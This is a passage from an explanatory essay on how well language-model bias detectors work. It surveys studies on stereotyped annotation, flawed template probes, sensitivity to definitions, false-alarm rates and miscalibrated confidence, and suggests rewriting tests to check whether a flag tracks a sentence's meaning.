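The evidence rule probably contributed to these misses, but removing it wouldn't solve the problem. A detector that receives only the text must judge identical texts the same way. Suppose newspapers in two towns both print the earlier sentence about immigrants committing 30 thefts, but one town had 300 thefts in total and the other had 35. Leaving out the total is far more misleading in the first town, but the detector gets the same sentence from both, so it can't be right about both. A model may have learned national crime figures in training, but it is unlikely to have learned the number of thefts in a small town.

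Joshi and colleagues suggest letting the system look up other documents. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, shows how a second text can help. It compares the impression a headline and image create with the judgement a reader would form after seeing the full context. A preview counts as misleading if the context substantially changes the reader's judgement, for example about who was responsible, but not if it only adds detail. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on more than 84% of the previews, and the study kept only those. Whole articles are harder to check this way because they have no obvious second text, so a critic first has to decide what they should have included.

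### When the detector has the bias

Researchers increasingly use language models as annotators, so a model's associations can end up in the labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on texts that differed only in a person's name or in dialect. The names appeared in 211 short biographies. For the dialect test, Törnberg wrote 35 texts in both standard American English and African American English. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was self-disciplined or the text was toxic.

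Self-discipline is probably the trait on his list closest to being hard-working. On average, the models attributed it less often to people with minority names than to people with White names, by 6.0 percentage points for Black names and about 3 points for Asian, Hispanic and Arab names. Dialect made a much larger difference:

| Question | Change when the text was in African American English |
|---|---|
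| Is the tone professional? | −77 points |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 points |
| Is the speaker self-disciplined? | −15 points |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points |

Some of these gaps are better evidence of prejudice than others. Whether a tone is professional depends partly on convention, so a model's rating could reflect the convention rather than prejudice. The gap in toxicity ratings is harder to explain that way, because both versions conveyed the same message. Törnberg didn't ask the models whether the texts were biased, and the toxicity question is the closest of these to a bias detector's task.

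Despite the penalty for dialect, all 19 models were more willing to hire people with Black or Arab names than people with White names. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected when training against the best-known form of discrimination. Someone who checked only names and hiring could therefore miss the dialect penalty and conclude that the models favour minorities.

The usual check, which compares a model's labels with human labels on a small sample, probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If 20 posts in a sample of 200 are in African American English, a gap of nine points would add about two toxic labels among those 20, which a researcher could easily put down to chance. In a million posts with the same mix, it would add about 9,000.

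### Tests that distort what they measure

An auditor might look for this kind of bias by putting different groups into the same sentence, but the sentence itself can create a difference. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) had models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, using templates such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than average.

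Kohankhaki and colleagues think this result more likely comes from unusual phrasing than from prejudice against White people in the models. In their account, American writers often mention race when a person isn't White and leave it out when the person is, which makes "White cartoonist" an unusual phrase. The explanation is plausible but untested, because a proper test would require training a model on text that mentions race consistently. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

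The same problem could affect a test that replaces "hard-working immigrants" with "hard-working locals", if the second phrase is less common. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing a version that names no group, which here would be "hard-working people".

Even a natural pair of sentences can mislead. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, measured how likely a language model considers a description after each of two groups. These are the scores from Llama-3.1-8B, where a number closer to zero means more likely:

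| | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The first row suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths, and the second suggests that it associates them with being bad at maths. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the general preference for "girls" and leaves 0.15, a slight lean towards the usual stereotype about boys. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17–30% of the stereotypes gave contradictory results like these when the researchers used only one pair.

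### What a flag can support

A flag means at most that a text resembles texts that count as biased under some definition, so a user who doesn't know the definition can't tell what the flag is about. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated news articles for "linguistic bias" from 1 to 6, using different definitions. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Changing the definition usually shifted the ratings of the four models tested roughly 1.3 to 4 times as much as it shifted the human ratings, although it barely changed Llama's ratings of gender bias.

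How strongly a flag indicates bias also depends on how common biased texts are. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured how often models flag harmless content and how often they miss harmful content. The table includes three of those models and the system Joshi and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

| Detector | Flags harmless texts | Misses harmful or biased texts | Flags that are right if half the texts are bad | Flags that are right if a tenth are bad |
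|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 52% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 82% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 89% | 48% |
| MABPD | 16% | 15% | 84% | 37% |

If only a tenth of a newspaper's sentences were biased and error rates stayed the same, most flags from any of these detectors would be false alarms. Joshi and colleagues describe their system's output as an early warning rather than a verdict, which seems right. An unflagged text may still be biased, especially through praise or omission.

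A detector's confidence doesn't reliably separate correct flags from incorrect ones. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels from people or from language models. When the labels came from people, 2–14% of the classifiers' mistakes had confidence above 0.90. The range was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

Rewriting the sentence is a better check. In this invented example, a detector scores each sentence from 0 to 1:

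| Sentence | With "immigrants" | With "locals" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… are lazy." | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "… work hard." | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "The cannery hired 40 … in November." | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The third sentence doesn't generalise about anyone, so the same gap there suggests that the detector is responding to the word itself. The first two gaps alone could reflect a reasonable view that generalising about immigrants does more harm than generalising about locals. The user can also reword a claim without changing its meaning. "People who moved here from abroad work hard" should score about the same as "Immigrants work hard", and a large drop would also suggest that the detector is responding to the word.

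Adding context, as with the two continuations of "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants", tests whether a detector's flag changes when the meaning does. Context can also reduce a model's reliance on stereotypes. In the study by Vedula and colleagues, the open-weight models showed bias on questions that signalled a group without naming it, but this bias nearly disappeared when the text contained the answer, with a mean score of 0.03.

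The user can then ask several people what the sentence claims, without mentioning the flag. One person's agreement adds little, because in the study by Wessel and colleagues, people who rated the same article under the same definition of linguistic bias agreed only slightly (0.17 on a measure similar to kappa). Asking more models is a poor substitute, since they often make the same mistake, as all six did with the health agency. If most readers independently paraphrase the sentence as a generalisation about immigrants, the user has good grounds for calling it a stereotype, but would need other evidence to call the writer prejudiced.
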